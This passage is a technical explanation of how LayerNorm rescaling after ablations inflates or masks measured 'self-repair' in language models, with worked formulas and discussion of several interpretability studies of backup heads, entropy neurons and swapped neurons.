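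Rushing and Nanda saw logits rise in this way in Pythia-160M, a parallel model. When they replaced the output of one of its last-layer heads with zeros, the logit went up on some tokens even though the head had a positive direct effect. Only the final normalisation could respond to the ablation, so the change of scale must have outweighed the loss of the head's contribution.

### Heads with other components after them

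Most heads do have later components that can respond to an ablation. The derivation is the same, except that r′ now also contains the changes in those components' outputs. Let R be the sum of the changes in their frozen direct effects. Then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit − b) + (S/S′)·(ΔDE + R)

and

self-repair = R + (S/S′ − 1)·(logit − b + ΔDE + R)

Here R is the part of self-repair that comes from components, and the rest is the rescaling term. Suppose that in the example a backup head adds 0.2 to the logit, measured at the old scale. The logit then falls by less than 0.01, and the measured self-repair is 0.494, of which 0.2 comes from the backup head and 0.294 from the rescaling. Without separating the two, one would conclude that other components had replaced almost all of the ablated head's contribution, when they had replaced two fifths of it.

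R can be negative, for example if a later neuron depended on the ablated head and now writes less towards the correct token. With an R of −0.3, the example gives

Δlogit = 0.30 + 1.02 × (−0.8) = −0.516

This is almost exactly the −0.5 expected if nothing downstream had responded. The rescaling can therefore hide a substantial change in a later component, so that an experiment shows almost no self-repair.

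The rescaling term covers only the final normalisation, so it omits some of the effects normalisation can have after an ablation. Ablating a head in the middle of the network also changes the scales used to normalise the inputs to later attention and MLP layers. If this changes those layers' outputs, that change is included in R.

### Tokens with low logits, and gaps between tokens

In all the examples so far, the token had a large positive logit and the head promoted it. Multiplying by 1.02 makes a negative scale-dependent logit more negative. For a scale-dependent logit of −5, the first term of the formula is 0.02 × (−5) = −0.10.

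Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on this token lowers the logit by 0.61, which is 0.11 more than the head contributed, so measured self-repair is −0.11. Rushing and Nanda would class this negative value as downstream breakage, although this example has nothing downstream that could break.

A similar problem arises when a head suppresses a token that the rest of the model favours. If the logit is again 15 but the head's direct effect is −0.5, removing the head should raise the logit by 0.5. Because the scale is smaller after the removal, the logit actually rises by 0.30 + 0.51 = 0.81. A component that compensated for the loss would have kept the rise below 0.5.

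So rescaling looks like compensation only if the head's direct effect and the remaining scale-dependent logit have the same sign when S′ is smaller than S, or opposite signs when S′ is larger. With S/S′ = 0.98, ablating the helpful head in the original example lowers the logit by 0.79, and measured self-repair is −0.29.

These signs are meaningful only for centred logits. Suppose the correct token has an uncentred logit of −85, the vocabulary average is −100, and every b is zero. Multiplying by 1.02 lowers the token's uncentred logit by 1.7 and the average by 2. The token's centred logit therefore rises by 0.3, from 15 to 15.3, which matches the formula.

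For two tokens A and B with b equal to zero, the first term of the formula changes the gap between their logits by

(S/S′ − 1)·(logit of A − logit of B)

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a 10-logit gap, which widens by 0.2 when S/S′ is 1.02. They note that this is not trivial compared with a typical direct effect. If b differs between the two tokens, one has to subtract that difference from the gap before scaling it.

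Rescaling can change the difference between two tokens' logits much less than it changes either logit, because most of the change is common to both. In the GPT-2 small task where the model chooses between two names, the original logit difference was 2.57. A 2% increase adds only about 0.05 to this difference, while each name's logit would gain about 0.3 if it were near 15. Measuring the difference will therefore show much less apparent repair than measuring the correct name's logit in the same run.

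### A change of temperature

Multiplying every logit by the same number is equivalent to changing the softmax temperature. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines the softmax at temperature τ as the softmax of the logits divided by τ. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. If b is zero for every token, multiplying by S/S′ is the same as setting the temperature to S′/S. For example, an S/S′ of 1.02 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.98, which makes the model slightly more confident.

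When b is zero, rescaling changes only the temperature, so it cannot change the ranking of the tokens. If an ablation changes the ranking in such a model, the cause is a change in some component's output, such as the loss of the ablated head's own contribution.

When b differs between tokens, rescaling can occasionally reverse a close ranking. Suppose token A has a scale-dependent logit of 10 and a b of 0, while token B has a scale-dependent logit of 8 and a b of 2.03, for a total of 10.03. Multiplying the scale-dependent parts by 1.02 raises A to 10.20 and B to 10.19, so A now ranks above B.

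*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that rely almost entirely on this temperature effect. These entropy neurons write long vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing, so they have little direct effect on any token but change the length of the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B by setting them to their mean activation. On 4,000 tokens, they found a set of neurons whose ablation changed how spread out the predicted probabilities were, with minimal effect on which token ranked first. Unlike these neurons, an attention head usually writes towards particular tokens, so ablating it can change both the temperature and the ranking.

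The temperature view also shows why a token's logit can rise with almost no improvement in the prediction. Suppose two tokens share nearly all the probability, with logits of 15 and 12.8, so the first has a probability of 90.0%. Multiplying both logits by 1.02 raises the first by 0.30, but it also raises the second by 0.26, so the first token's probability grows only to 90.4%.

If the correct token is the second one, the two measures move in opposite directions. Its logit rises by 0.26, which counts towards self-repair, but its probability falls from 10.0% to 9.6% because the sharper distribution favours the wrong token, which was already ahead. This agrees with another finding by Stolfo and colleagues, that neurons which lower the model's confidence make its predictions worse when it is right and better when it is wrong.

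### Whether the rescaling counts as self-repair

In the original example, the experiment correctly measures that the logit falls by only 0.21. Whether the missing 0.29 counts as self-repair depends on how one defines the direct effect that is subtracted from the change in the logit, and researchers define it in different ways.

To measure a component's direct effect, one holds everything else fixed, and one has to decide whether that includes S. One can treat S as a separate quantity between the head and the logit and hold it at its original value. Or one can treat the division by S as part of computing the logit from the residual stream, in which case S has to change whenever the residual stream does.

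Rushing and Nanda hold S fixed, so a change of scale appears as self-repair. They had expected nearly all self-repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers. They came to see the part due to LayerNorm as a side effect of how ablations change the residual stream's length.

Stolfo and colleagues also hold the denominator fixed when they calculate a direct effect, but they measure the absolute change in the model's loss instead of the change in one logit. Their neurons are in the last layer, so any difference between the total and the direct effect comes from the scale. In GPT-2 small, they found no significant difference for 100 randomly selected neurons but a substantial one for six entropy neurons. They interpret this difference as the way entropy neurons normally influence the output. Rushing and Nanda separate the direct effect from the scale in the same way, but they interpret the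 part that passes through the scale as the network's response to losing the ablated component.

Baroni and colleagues instead treat the recomputed direct effect as the true one and direct logit attribution as an approximation of it. To apply their definition to our example, we put the replacement output into the last residual stream and recompute the scale and the logit. The logit falls by 0.21. Ablating a last-layer head in a parallel model is the same operation, so it also gives −0.21. Self-repair is therefore −0.21 − (−0.21) = 0, as it would be for any last-layer head in a parallel model.

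The replacement has to be the same in both calculations. Suppose removing the head altogether gives S/S′ = 1.02, but a resample ablation inserts a vector that restores part of the lost length, so the ratio is only 1.01. If the replacement again has no direct effect, the resample ablation lowers the logit by 0.355. Subtracting this from the 0.21 drop under complete removal gives a "self-repair" of −0.145, which comes entirely from the mismatch between the two replacements.

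McGrath and colleagues use two measures of compensation, only one of which includes the rescaling. The first is the difference between a layer's total and direct effects, which includes the rescaling because the direct effect uses the original scale. The second, the "compensatory effect", is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all layers after the ablated one. They assume that the direct effects of earlier layers don't change, which is true only if both runs use the same scale, since a new scale would alter every layer's term. On this reading, the compensatory effect contains only changes in what the later layers write. For the head in our example, it would be zero, while the difference between total and direct effect would still be 0.29.

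Ahmad and colleagues avoid most of the rescaling without freezing anything. They use true-or-false questions and measure the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They measure a later neuron's contribution to this margin by replacing its activation with the value from a matching prompt that has the opposite answer, and recording how far the margin falls. Their measure of compensation is how much this contribution changes between the intact model and one where they have already altered an important earlier neuron.

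Within the altered model, both margins have already gone through nearly the same rescaling, so subtracting one from the other almost cancels the large first term of the two-term formula. The later neuron's own contribution is still multiplied by about S/S′. With a ratio of 1.02, a contribution of 1 becomes 1.02, whereas a logit of 15 would have risen by 0.3. In the cases they audited, Ahmad and colleagues find that renormalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in contributions. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, because their estimate is of a different quantity that includes the rescaling of the whole logit.

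## When an ablation lowers the scale and when it raises it

The two-term formula implies that rescaling raises a positive logit if an ablation makes S′ smaller than S, and lowers it if S′ is larger. Whether S′ is smaller or larger depends on how the ablation changes the length of the final residual stream.

### The length after a removal

Let Δ be the change that an ablation makes to the last residual stream. The new squared length is

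‖r + Δ‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·Δ + ‖Δ‖²

For LayerNorm, r and Δ stand for the centred vectors. The scale is proportional to the length, so S/S′ = ‖r‖/‖r + Δ‖. The squared length after the ablation is ‖r + Δ‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·Δ + ‖Δ‖². Since ‖Δ‖² is never negative, the stream gets shorter only if Δ points against r strongly enough for 2r·Δ to outweigh ‖Δ‖².

Zero ablation of a last-layer head in a parallel model removes the head's output c and changes nothing else, so Δ = −c and

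‖r − c‖² = ‖r‖² − 2r·c + ‖c‖²

Suppose the stream has length 100, the head's output has length 10, and the cosine between them is 0.25. Then r·c is 250, and the squared length falls from 10,000 to 10,000 − 500 + 100 = 9,600. The new length is about 98, which gives S/S′ = 1.02.

A head's output tends to align with the stream partly because it is itself one of the vectors in the sum. Write q for the sum of all the other components, so that r = q + c. The squared length that disappears with the head is then

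‖r‖² − ‖q‖² = 2q·c + ‖c‖²

In the example this is 300 + 100, where the 300 comes from the head's overlap with the other components and the 100 is the head's squared length. Removing a head that is perpendicular to everything else still shortens the stream. Removal lengthens the stream only if q·c is below −‖c‖²/2, which means the head was cancelling a good part of what the others wrote.

### What a replacement puts back

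Mean and resample ablation replace the head's output with another vector c′, so the new stream is q + c′. A c′ perpendicular to q adds its own squared length but doesn't restore the overlap. In the example, an unrelated output of length 10 restores 100 of the 400 in squared length that the removal took away. Rushing and Nanda are therefore nearly right when they argue that an unrelated output is unlikely to align with the stream and so won't bring the length back up.

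| What replaces the head's output (perpendicular to q) | Squared length | Length | S/S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero ablation) | 9,600 | 98.0 | 1.021 |
| Average output, of length 6 | 9,636 | 98.2 | 1.019 |
| Unrelated output, of length 10 | 9,700 | 98.5 | 1.015 |
| Unrelated output, of length 30 | 10,500 | 102.5 | 0.976 |

In the last row, the squared term dominates because the head wrote little on the original text and a lot on the other one, so the ablation lengthens the stream. A short replacement can also lengthen the stream if it aligns with q better than the original did.

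The average output is shorter than a typical output because the parts that vary from text to text largely cancel in the average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If we average over all the texts that could supply the replacement, the squared lengths satisfy an exact relation:

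average of ‖q + c′‖² = ‖q + c̄‖² + average of ‖c′ − c̄‖²

The left side is the squared length under resample ablation. The first term on the right is the squared length under mean ablation, and the second measures how much the head's output varies. On average, resample ablation therefore leaves a longer stream than mean ablation, although a particular draw may not. Zero ablation leaves the shortest stream of the three unless the head's average output points against the rest of the stream.

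### The comparison in Pythia-160M

Rushing and Nanda compared the three ablations on L11H2, which is head 2 in the last layer of Pythia-160M (layers and heads are numbered from zero). They ran the model on a million tokens of the Pile, kept the 2% on which the head had the highest direct effect, and calculated S/S′ for each.

| Ablation | Tokens on which S/S′ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
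| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The relation above predicts this order. Under resample ablation, the scale still did not fall on about 1,900 of the 20,000 selected tokens.

These percentages measure how often the scale falls, but not by how much. Rushing and Nanda chose L11H2 because it demonstrates the phenomenon well, so other heads may show it less often.

Zero-ablating another head in the same layer can raise the logit of the token that head promotes. Rushing and Nanda call this head L11H10 in their text but L11H0 in the caption of their plot. L11H0 is more likely to be right, because they also name it in an appendix plot of stream lengths.

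The tokens in that plot are not selected by direct effect, and zero ablation shortens the residual stream the most. Rushing and Nanda do not find it surprising that ablating a last-layer head reduces the stream's length by around 5%. They cite earlier work finding that the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so late heads should matter for its length.

A 5% drop in the stream's length is large for a single head. Removing a vector that has cosine ρ with the stream leaves at least √(1 − ρ²) of the stream's original length, so a 5% drop requires a cosine of at least 0.31. A head could cause this drop with an output nearly a third as long as the whole stream and perpendicular to the rest of it. A shorter output would have to overlap more with the other components, and at a tenth of the stream's length, its cosine with the stream would have to be about 0.54.

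A drop of this size also makes it much easier for the logit to rise. For a scale-dependent logit of 15, the break-even direct effect grows from about 0.29 when S/S′ is 1.02 to 0.75 when the stream is 5% shorter.

The type of ablation matters more for some heads than for others. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of L11H3 changes the scale much more than mean or resample ablation does, while all three give similar ratios for another head in the same layer (L11H11 in the paper's text, L11H10 in the caption). Rushing and Nanda don't explain the difference, but splitting a head's output into its average and its variation suggests a reason. If a head writes a long, nearly constant vector, mean and resample ablation keep most of it, and only zero ablation removes it. If a head writes almost nothing on most texts, its average output and its output on a random text are both close to zero, so the three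 ablations do nearly the same thing.

The GPT-2 small ratios do not isolate the head's own vector, however, because Δ also contains the response of the last MLP layer.

### Why selecting on direct effect strengthens the fall

Researchers tend to study a head on the tokens where it has a high direct effect, because it seems to be doing its job there. Rushing and Nanda note that this choice exaggerates the fall in scale. When a head strongly predicts the correct next token, other components are probably predicting it too, so their outputs share a direction with the head's.

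The token's own unembedding direction w accounts for only part of this. If ρ is now the cosine between r and w, the overlap along w shortens the stream by a fraction of roughly

ρ² · DE/(logit − b)

This is the head's share of the scale-dependent logit multiplied by the squared cosine. For a direct effect of 0.5, a scale-dependent logit of 15 and a cosine of 0.3, it is 0.3%. To reach 2% or more, the head's output has to align with other components' outputs in additional directions, for example by also promoting related words, or the head has to write a long vector.

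Selection also favours long vectors. The direct effect is (w·c)/S, so a head is more likely to get into the top 2% on tokens where its output is unusually long. A replacement from a random text will typically be shorter. Suppose the original output has length 20, the replacement has length 10, and both are perpendicular to the rest of the stream. The stream's squared length then falls by 400 − 100 = 300 because of the difference in length alone.

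Without selection, this second effect would average out, because the original and the replacement would both be ordinary outputs of the same head, equally likely to be longer. The scale would fall on average only to the extent that a head's output fits its own context better than a random context. The 90.66% for resample ablation therefore should not be applied to the other 98% of tokens. Selection matters less for zero ablation, because nothing replaces the lost vector.

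A component can also change the scale a lot without having a high direct effect. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues describe change the scale with almost no direct effect, so ranking tokens by such a neuron's direct effect would be a poor way to find where it changes the scale most.

### Components that oppose the stream

The argument so far assumes that a component's output points mostly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, but many components' outputs do not. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it was added to, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school maths problems. The cosine was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. For the rest of the first half it was largely negative, so these layers were erasing part of what the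 stream contained. Around the middle it switched sharply to positive.

Late components, where direct logit attribution is most useful, thus tend to lengthen the residual stream, and removing them should shorten it. Removing the erasing layers could lengthen it. But Csordás and colleagues compared each layer with the stream at that depth, whereas S depends on the final residual stream, which also includes the output of all later layers.

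Those later layers may undo some of what a component wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) averaged the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. The average was around −0.2 in five of seven model families, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, and Pythia was not tested. The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, so it is less relevant to the late heads that Rushing and Nanda studied.

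Removing a layer's output c from the final sum raises the scale only if q·c is below −‖c‖²/2. If the next layer's output is as long as c and has a cosine of −0.2 with it, it contributes only −0.2‖c‖² to q·c. It would have to be more than two and a half times as long as c to cross the threshold alone. The correction still lowers q·c, so removing c shortens the stream less than it otherwise would.

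In an actual ablation, the correction also changes. Patrawala and colleagues intervened on one layer and showed that the next layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the first layer's output. If a layer's output c is removed and the next layer then stops writing −0.2c, Δ is −0.8c instead of −c. The expansion still gives the exact new length as long as Δ includes every such response.

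### Counterfactual swaps

A counterfactual swap replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt that has the opposite answer. This removes the original signal and inserts the opposite one, so it moves the residual stream further than deletion does.

Ahmad and colleagues swap the activations of one or two "core" neurons that carry about half of a model's true-or-false verdict. They also exaggerate the swap, moving the activation two, three or four times as far as the matching prompt would. With d for the change made by a full swap and k for the multiple, the expansion becomes

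‖r + kd‖² = ‖r‖² + 2k r·d + k²‖d‖²

The inserted signal opposes the answer that the stream favours, so r·d is negative and a small swap shortens the stream. As k grows, the k² term eventually outweighs the negative linear term. The stream is shortest at k = −r·d/‖d‖² and returns to its original length at twice that value.

In the earlier example, suppose the head outputs exactly −c on the opposite prompt, so that d = −2c. Deleting the head gave a length of 98.0. A full swap gives 97.0, a double swap 98.0 and a triple swap 103.0. An ordinary swap can therefore shorten the stream more than a deletion does, and a sufficiently exaggerated swap can lengthen it.

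Ahmad and colleagues measured S/S′ on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. Values below 1 mean that the stream became longer.

| Model and statement | Full swap | Double | Triple | Fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, true | 1.023 | 1.060 | 1.105 | 1.157 |
| Llama-3-8B, false | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B, true | 0.997 | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.926 |
| Gemma-2-9B, false | 1.080 | 1.103 | 1.089 | 1.086 |
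| Qwen2.5-7B, true | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.941 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false | 1.024 | 1.033 | 1.017 | 0.985 |

The proposed explanation for the differences between models is their number of core neurons. Gemma and Qwen have two, so a swap inserts two enlarged vectors and the squared term dominates by the double swap. Llama has one, and on true statements the norm of its residual stream keeps falling up to the fourfold swap.

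This fits the true statements but not the false ones. On false statements, Gemma's residual stream stays shorter than the original at every dose, and Qwen's does not become longer than the original until somewhere between the triple and fourfold swaps. The length for Qwen's false statements falls and then rises, as the expansion predicts for a single fixed direction, but the lengthening for Gemma's true statements levels off where the squared term should make it accelerate. Many layers follow the core neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that the later components' responses also affect the length.

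Their finding that renormalisation explains little of the compensation they observed rests on these measured ratios, so it holds for swaps. They expect deletions to shrink the stream, because a deletion removes a vector without inserting one on the other side. They therefore keep a control that freezes the final scale for any version of their experiment that deletes the core neurons.

A swap can also change the scale. On Gemma's false statements, the ratio is already 1.08 at the full swap, before any exaggeration, which would raise a scale-dependent logit from 15 to 16.2.

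## How much of measured self-repair the rescaling accounts for

For a last-layer head in a parallel model, rescaling accounts for all of the measured self-repair, because only the final LayerNorm scale can change in response to the ablation. When an earlier head is ablated, later heads and MLP layers may also change their outputs, so Rushing and Nanda use subtraction to separate those changes from the rescaling.

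### Subtracting what the later components did

After ablating a head, they compare the direct effect of every later head and MLP layer with its value in the unmodified run, and add up the changes. They assign whatever self-repair is left over to LayerNorm:

LayerNorm part = self-repair − Σ ΔDE(later heads) − Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers)

The two sums add up to R from the derivation for heads with other components after them. The remainder is therefore exactly the rescaling term, (S/S′ − 1)·(logit − b + ΔDE + R).

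This works only because every direct effect uses the original scale S. Take the earlier example, in which the logit is 15, the ablated head's direct effect is 0.5, S/S′ is 1.02 and a backup head adds 0.2. Self-repair is 0.494, and subtracting 0.2 leaves a rescaling term of 0.294. Suppose the later components contributed 6 to the original logit and we measure them after the ablation with S′ instead. Their total rises to 6.2 × 1.02 = 6.324, which looks like a response of 0.324. That leaves only 0.17 for LayerNorm, because 0.124 of the rescaling has been counted as part of the later components' response.

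Rushing and Nanda also describe a more direct test. They ablate a head, hold the output of every later component at its original value, and let only the normalisation factor change. This recovers a significant part of the logit compared with a run that also holds the factor fixed. The test may give a different number from the subtraction, because the later components' responses also affect the length of the final residual stream. If a backup head writes nearly the same vector as the ablated head, it restores some of the lost length, so the rescaling term will be smaller in the full ablation than in the test.

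Rushing and Nanda experimented on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. They generally ran the Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million tokens of the Pile and used fewer tokens for Llama-7B. For each head, they kept the 2% of tokens on which it had the highest direct effect, resample-ablated it there and calculated the rescaling term. They then averaged the results over the heads in each layer.

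The rescaling term is significant in the later layers. This is expected because the residual stream grows from layer to layer. An early head writes a vector that is short compared with the final stream, so removing it barely changes S, although the layers that depended on it may then write something different. The layer averages can hide large differences between heads in the same layer.

### What the 30% measures

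Rushing and Nanda put the effect at around 30%, but they describe this percentage in three ways. For each token, they divide the rescaling term by the ablated head's original direct effect. They clip the results to between 0% and 100%, then average them over the top 2% of tokens. The averages are around 30% across many layers of most of their models.

The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, but the introduction and discussion describe it as a share of self-repair. An appendix adds that, because of the capping, the figure could mean that the rescaling term is larger than the direct effect in 30% of cases.

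To see how far such readings can diverge, take a last-layer head in a parallel model and four tokens with a logit of 15 and an S/S′ of 1.02. The head's direct effects on them are 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4, so the rescaling terms are 0.298, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.22. The same four tokens then give all of these percentages:

| Way of summarising the four tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of the direct effect, uncapped | 97% |
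| Average share of the direct effect, capped | 48% |
| Tokens on which the rescaling term exceeds the direct effect | 25% |
| Sum of the rescaling terms divided by the sum of the direct effects | 19% |
| Rescaling term as a share of self-repair | 100% |

Capping is needed because most heads have almost no direct effect on most tokens. A rescaling term of 0.29 is 29,000% of a direct effect of 0.001, and one such token among a thousand would raise the average by 29 percentage points. When Rushing and Nanda averaged over all tokens without capping, they got extreme values they considered uninterpretable.

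But capping also biases the average upward. If the rescaling term were +60% of the direct effect on half of the tokens and −60% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 30%. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the scale decreased for more than 90% of the selected tokens in the Pythia-160M head L11H2. It could explain much of the result for heads whose scale increases and decreases more evenly across tokens.

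The reading in the appendix is best understood as an upper limit. Each token on which the rescaling term has the same sign as the direct effect and is at least as large counts as 100% in the average, so an average of 30% means that at most 30% of tokens are of this kind. The share would be exactly 30% only if the rescaling did nothing, or worked in the opposite direction, on all other tokens.

To convert 30% of the direct effect into a share of self-repair, we need to know how much of the direct effect was repaired. If self-repair restores all of a head's direct effect, rescaling accounts for 30% of the repair. If it restores 60%, rescaling accounts for half. Rushing and Nanda stress that repair is incomplete on average, so rescaling's share of self-repair should usually be above 30%, and they probably understate LayerNorm's part when they say it explains at most about 30% of self-repair.

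The share of self-repair due to rescaling is meaningless when there is no net self-repair. In the earlier example where a later neuron wrote 0.3 less after the ablation, the rescaling term was 0.284, which offset most of the neuron's drop but left the total self-repair at −0.016.

Ordinary values nevertheless produce a figure of about 30%. With a logit of 15, an S/S′ of 1.021 is enough for a head with a direct effect of 1, and about 1.010 is enough for a direct effect of 0.5. A head with a direct effect of 4 would need 1.11. Selecting the top 2% of tokens tends to make the scale fall further, which raises the figure, but it also makes the direct effect in the denominator larger, which lowers it.

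Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as evidence that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement of it. Their per-token plots support this caution. In Pythia-410M, they ablated four hand-picked heads on 5,000 tokens each. Two heads appeared to be repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. For the other two, the direct effect and the change in the logit had no clear relationship.

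We can't assume that neurons and backup heads account for the other 70%. Rushing and Nanda ablated the Llama-7B head L30H8 and ranked the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer by how much each repaired. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. These changes are measured with the original scale, so rescaling does not inflate them. But many other neurons change in the opposite direction, and the top neurons' contributions can add up to more than the whole direct effect, so only the net change of all later components can be compared with the rescaling term.

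### The indirect-object study

Rushing and Nanda present LayerNorm's part in self-repair as an entirely new finding. The 2022 study *Interpretability in the Wild* had already described backup heads in GPT-2 small. Rescaling could in principle account for some of the repair it measured, but the design of the two-name task keeps that share small.

According to Gong and colleagues, the 2022 study identified the backup heads by their direct effects after knocking out the main name-writing heads. These effects could be computed with either the original scale or the scale from the ablated run, but the choice changes a head's contribution only by the factor S/S′. If that factor is 1.02, a contribution of 0.20 becomes 0.204.

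Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout and reported the contributions of all the heads to the margin between the two names' logits. They calculated each run's contributions with that run's own final scale, so the numbers for the knockout run include any rescaling. In the table, "everything else" is what remains of the margin after subtracting the heads' contributions.

| Part of the model | Intact | Three heads ablated |
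|---|---|---|
| Three main name-writing heads | 2.519 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.567 | 1.680 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 |
| Everything else | 0.261 | 0.218 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 |

The main heads contributed 2.519, but the margin fell by only 0.284, so the self-repair is 2.235. For rescaling alone to raise the backup heads' contribution from 0.567 to 1.680, S would have to shrink to about a third of its original value. Rescaling could not change the total contribution of the other 133 heads from negative to positive.

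The rescaling term for the margin equals (1 − S′/S) times the margin after the ablation, if we ignore any difference in b between the two names. A 5% fall in S would give 0.11, about 5% of the self-repair. To produce all 2.235 of the self-repair, S would have to fall by almost 98%. The 2022 study used mean ablation, which normally changes the scale less than the zero ablation that Gong and colleagues use by default, so rescaling probably affects its results even less.

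Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads produce the repair. With the three main heads ablated, they held the eight backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. It fell even though the final scale could still change, so rescaling alone could not maintain the margin. The drop is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, which suggests that other components partly compensate when the backups are held fixed.

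### The Hydra effect study

McGrath and colleagues' measurements were more susceptible to rescaling because they tracked a single logit, that of the token Chinchilla 7B ranked highest for each prompt. This token's centred logit is the largest in the vocabulary and therefore positive. Since the model's final RMSNorm has no bias, any fall in S raises that logit.

When the logit fell by less than the direct effect, they attributed the difference to changes in the outputs of later layers. But they calculated the direct effects with the RMSNorm factor held fixed, whereas the ablation runs recomputed it. Some of the difference must therefore have come from the rescaling, although they don't report how much.

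Rescaling has less effect on the main repair figure in "The Hydra Effect". The paper concludes that, in the middle layers, attention layers contributing more and MLP layers erasing less together restore about 70% of the lost logit. This figure is based on the paper's "compensatory effect", which includes no rescaling if the direct effects in the ablated run are also computed with the original scale, as seems to be the case in the paper's method.

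The amount of self-repair attributed to later layers depends on which LayerNorm scale is used to measure their contributions. Suppose a layer has a direct effect of 2 on a logit of 15, later layers restore 1.4 of it when measured with the original scale, and the ratio of the original scale to the new one, S/S′, is 1.02. The later layers then restore 70% of the direct effect. Rescaling adds another 0.02 × (15 − 2 + 1.4) = 0.288, so the logit recovers 84% of the direct effect in total. If the later layers originally contributed 6 to the logit, measuring their new contribution with the new scale would raise the share attributed to them from 70% to 77%.

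To support the figure, McGrath and colleagues fit straight lines to the later layers' response against the ablated layer's direct effect. The slope is below one at every layer past layer 13. If rescaling contributed about the same amount on every prompt, it would shift the line up or down without changing its slope. Rescaling would make the slope steeper only if the scale fell more on prompts with larger direct effects.

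At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed layer explains 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The remaining 8% does not measure RMSNorm's contribution, because the fit leaves out the total change in the logit, where the rescaling would appear.

### Backup heads with every LayerNorm frozen

Gong and colleagues' experiment with frozen LayerNorms in GPT-2 small addresses a different question, whether rescaling can make heads look like backups. Their method scores each of the 141 heads other than the three main ones. They ablate the head once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed. Each time, they square the resulting changes in the logits and weight them by the tokens' original probabilities. The score is the second result minus the first, so a high score means the head matters more once the main heads are gone.

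Pairing each of the eight documented backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs, and a ranking's AUC is the share of these pairs in which the backup has the higher score. A random ranking would average 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1. The ordinary ranking's AUC of 0.941 means that about 63 pairs are in the wrong order. Despite this high AUC, only four of the ranking's top eight heads are documented backups.

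Gong and colleagues reused the intact model's LayerNorm denominators in the ablated runs. They first checked that reusing the denominators without an ablation reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. They averaged the results over four sets of prompts.

| LayerNorm treatment | AUC | Approximate number of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 0.941 | 63 |
| Denominators frozen | 0.983 | 18 |
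| Denominators and centring means frozen | 0.978 | 23 |

With the denominators frozen, the backups' average score fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so they kept about 80% of their growth. The other heads' average fell from −0.001 to −0.030. Normalisation had therefore been hiding a decline in the other heads' importance, and freezing the denominators widened the gap between the two groups.

The score is sensitive to rescaling because it includes any change in the model's predictions. If a head did nothing except lengthen the residual stream, ablating it would still sharpen or flatten the probabilities, and this would count as an effect of the head. Because of squaring, a 2% increase in every logit change raises each of the score's two parts by about 4%.

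Also freezing the means used for centring made little difference. LayerNorm normally subtracts the mean of the altered residual stream. Subtracting the original mean instead leaves a component along the all-ones vector, which passes into the next computation. Freezing only the denominators avoids this and is therefore the cleaner control.

The differences between ablation methods also fit this explanation. Without freezing, Gong and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.974 with mean ablation and 0.961 with resampling, both higher than with zero ablation, which tends to shorten the residual stream the most. This evidence is only indirect, because zero ablation can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the stream's length.

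The eight labels could themselves partly reflect rescaling, since the 2022 study found the backups by ablating other heads. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model, so a change of scale after an ablation cannot have influenced its labels. They chose heads that read the right name and could copy it to the output but contributed little. Three of the five heads on this list are documented backups. The scores identified the five with an AUC of 0.983, even without freezing.

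The experiment gives good evidence that the backup heads in this task are real. But an AUC depends only on how the heads are ranked, so it does not measure how much of the 2.235 in self-repair comes from rescaling.

### Swapped neurons and the 4.5% bound

Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of a later neuron's apparent response to their swaps of core neurons could come from rescaling. If only the final scale changed, the later neuron's contribution E to the answer margin would be multiplied by S/S′. Rescaling would then account for a change of

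(S/S′ − 1) · E

The largest share that rescaling accounts for in these measurements is 4.5%, for a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. On true statements, the neuron originally lowered the margin by 2.86. After the fourfold swap it raised the margin by 4.08, a change of 6.94. Rescaling multiplies the neuron's contribution by S/S′, which was 0.890, so rescaling alone would have changed the contribution by (0.890 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.315, or 4.5% of 6.94.

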